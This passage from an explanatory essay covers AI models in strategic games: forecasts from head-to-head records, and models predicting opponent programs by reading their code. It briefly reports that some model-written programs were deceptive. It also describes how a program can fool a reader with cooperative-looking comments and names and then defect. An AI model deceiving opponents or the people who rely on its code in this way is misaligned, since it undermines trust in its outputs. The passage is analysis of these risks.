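An Elo rating based on the whole tournament would not have shown this either. Claude and GPT-5.2 won three games each against each other, so a forecast based on that record would give even odds. But Claude won all three games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. Still, an arbiter who divided the stakes equally because of the 3–3 record could have been badly wrong about every game.

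### Predicting an opponent from its code

Models can make better-informed forecasts if they can read the opponent's strategy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models play program games. They tested whether models could predict what such programs would do and classify their strategies. They also had models write programs for repeated games and revise them between rounds. Some of these programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

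*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently arrived at a similar idea from research on training several agents at once. In both papers, a language model acts as an approximate interpreter, reading a program and estimating what the program will do without running it. This avoids the endless loop. For example, a reader who understands Oesterheld's program can see, without running any of the nested simulations, that two copies of it will cooperate.

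An estimate made by reading a program without running it can be wrong, and an opponent can try to make it wrong. A program might contain comments and function names that suggest cooperation, then defect. Running the program would reveal the defection, but a model that relied on the comments and names might miss it.

The programs in these tests are also much simpler than an agent as capable as the model predicting them. They are ordinary code, usually designed so that someone can follow their logic. If a side sent the model itself into a conflict, instead of a program the model had written, the model's behavior would be much harder to predict from its code, because it is a neural network.

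Payne's models did have to predict each other, but they lacked what made the Go adversaries so effective, which was a copy of the opponent to practise on. They also kept their forecasts private. Gemini never told GPT-5.2 that it expected a conventional attack, so GPT-5.2 could not respond to the prediction. The accuracy figures therefore measure forecasts that the opponent never saw, whereas two sides settling a dispute by simulation would both see the result.
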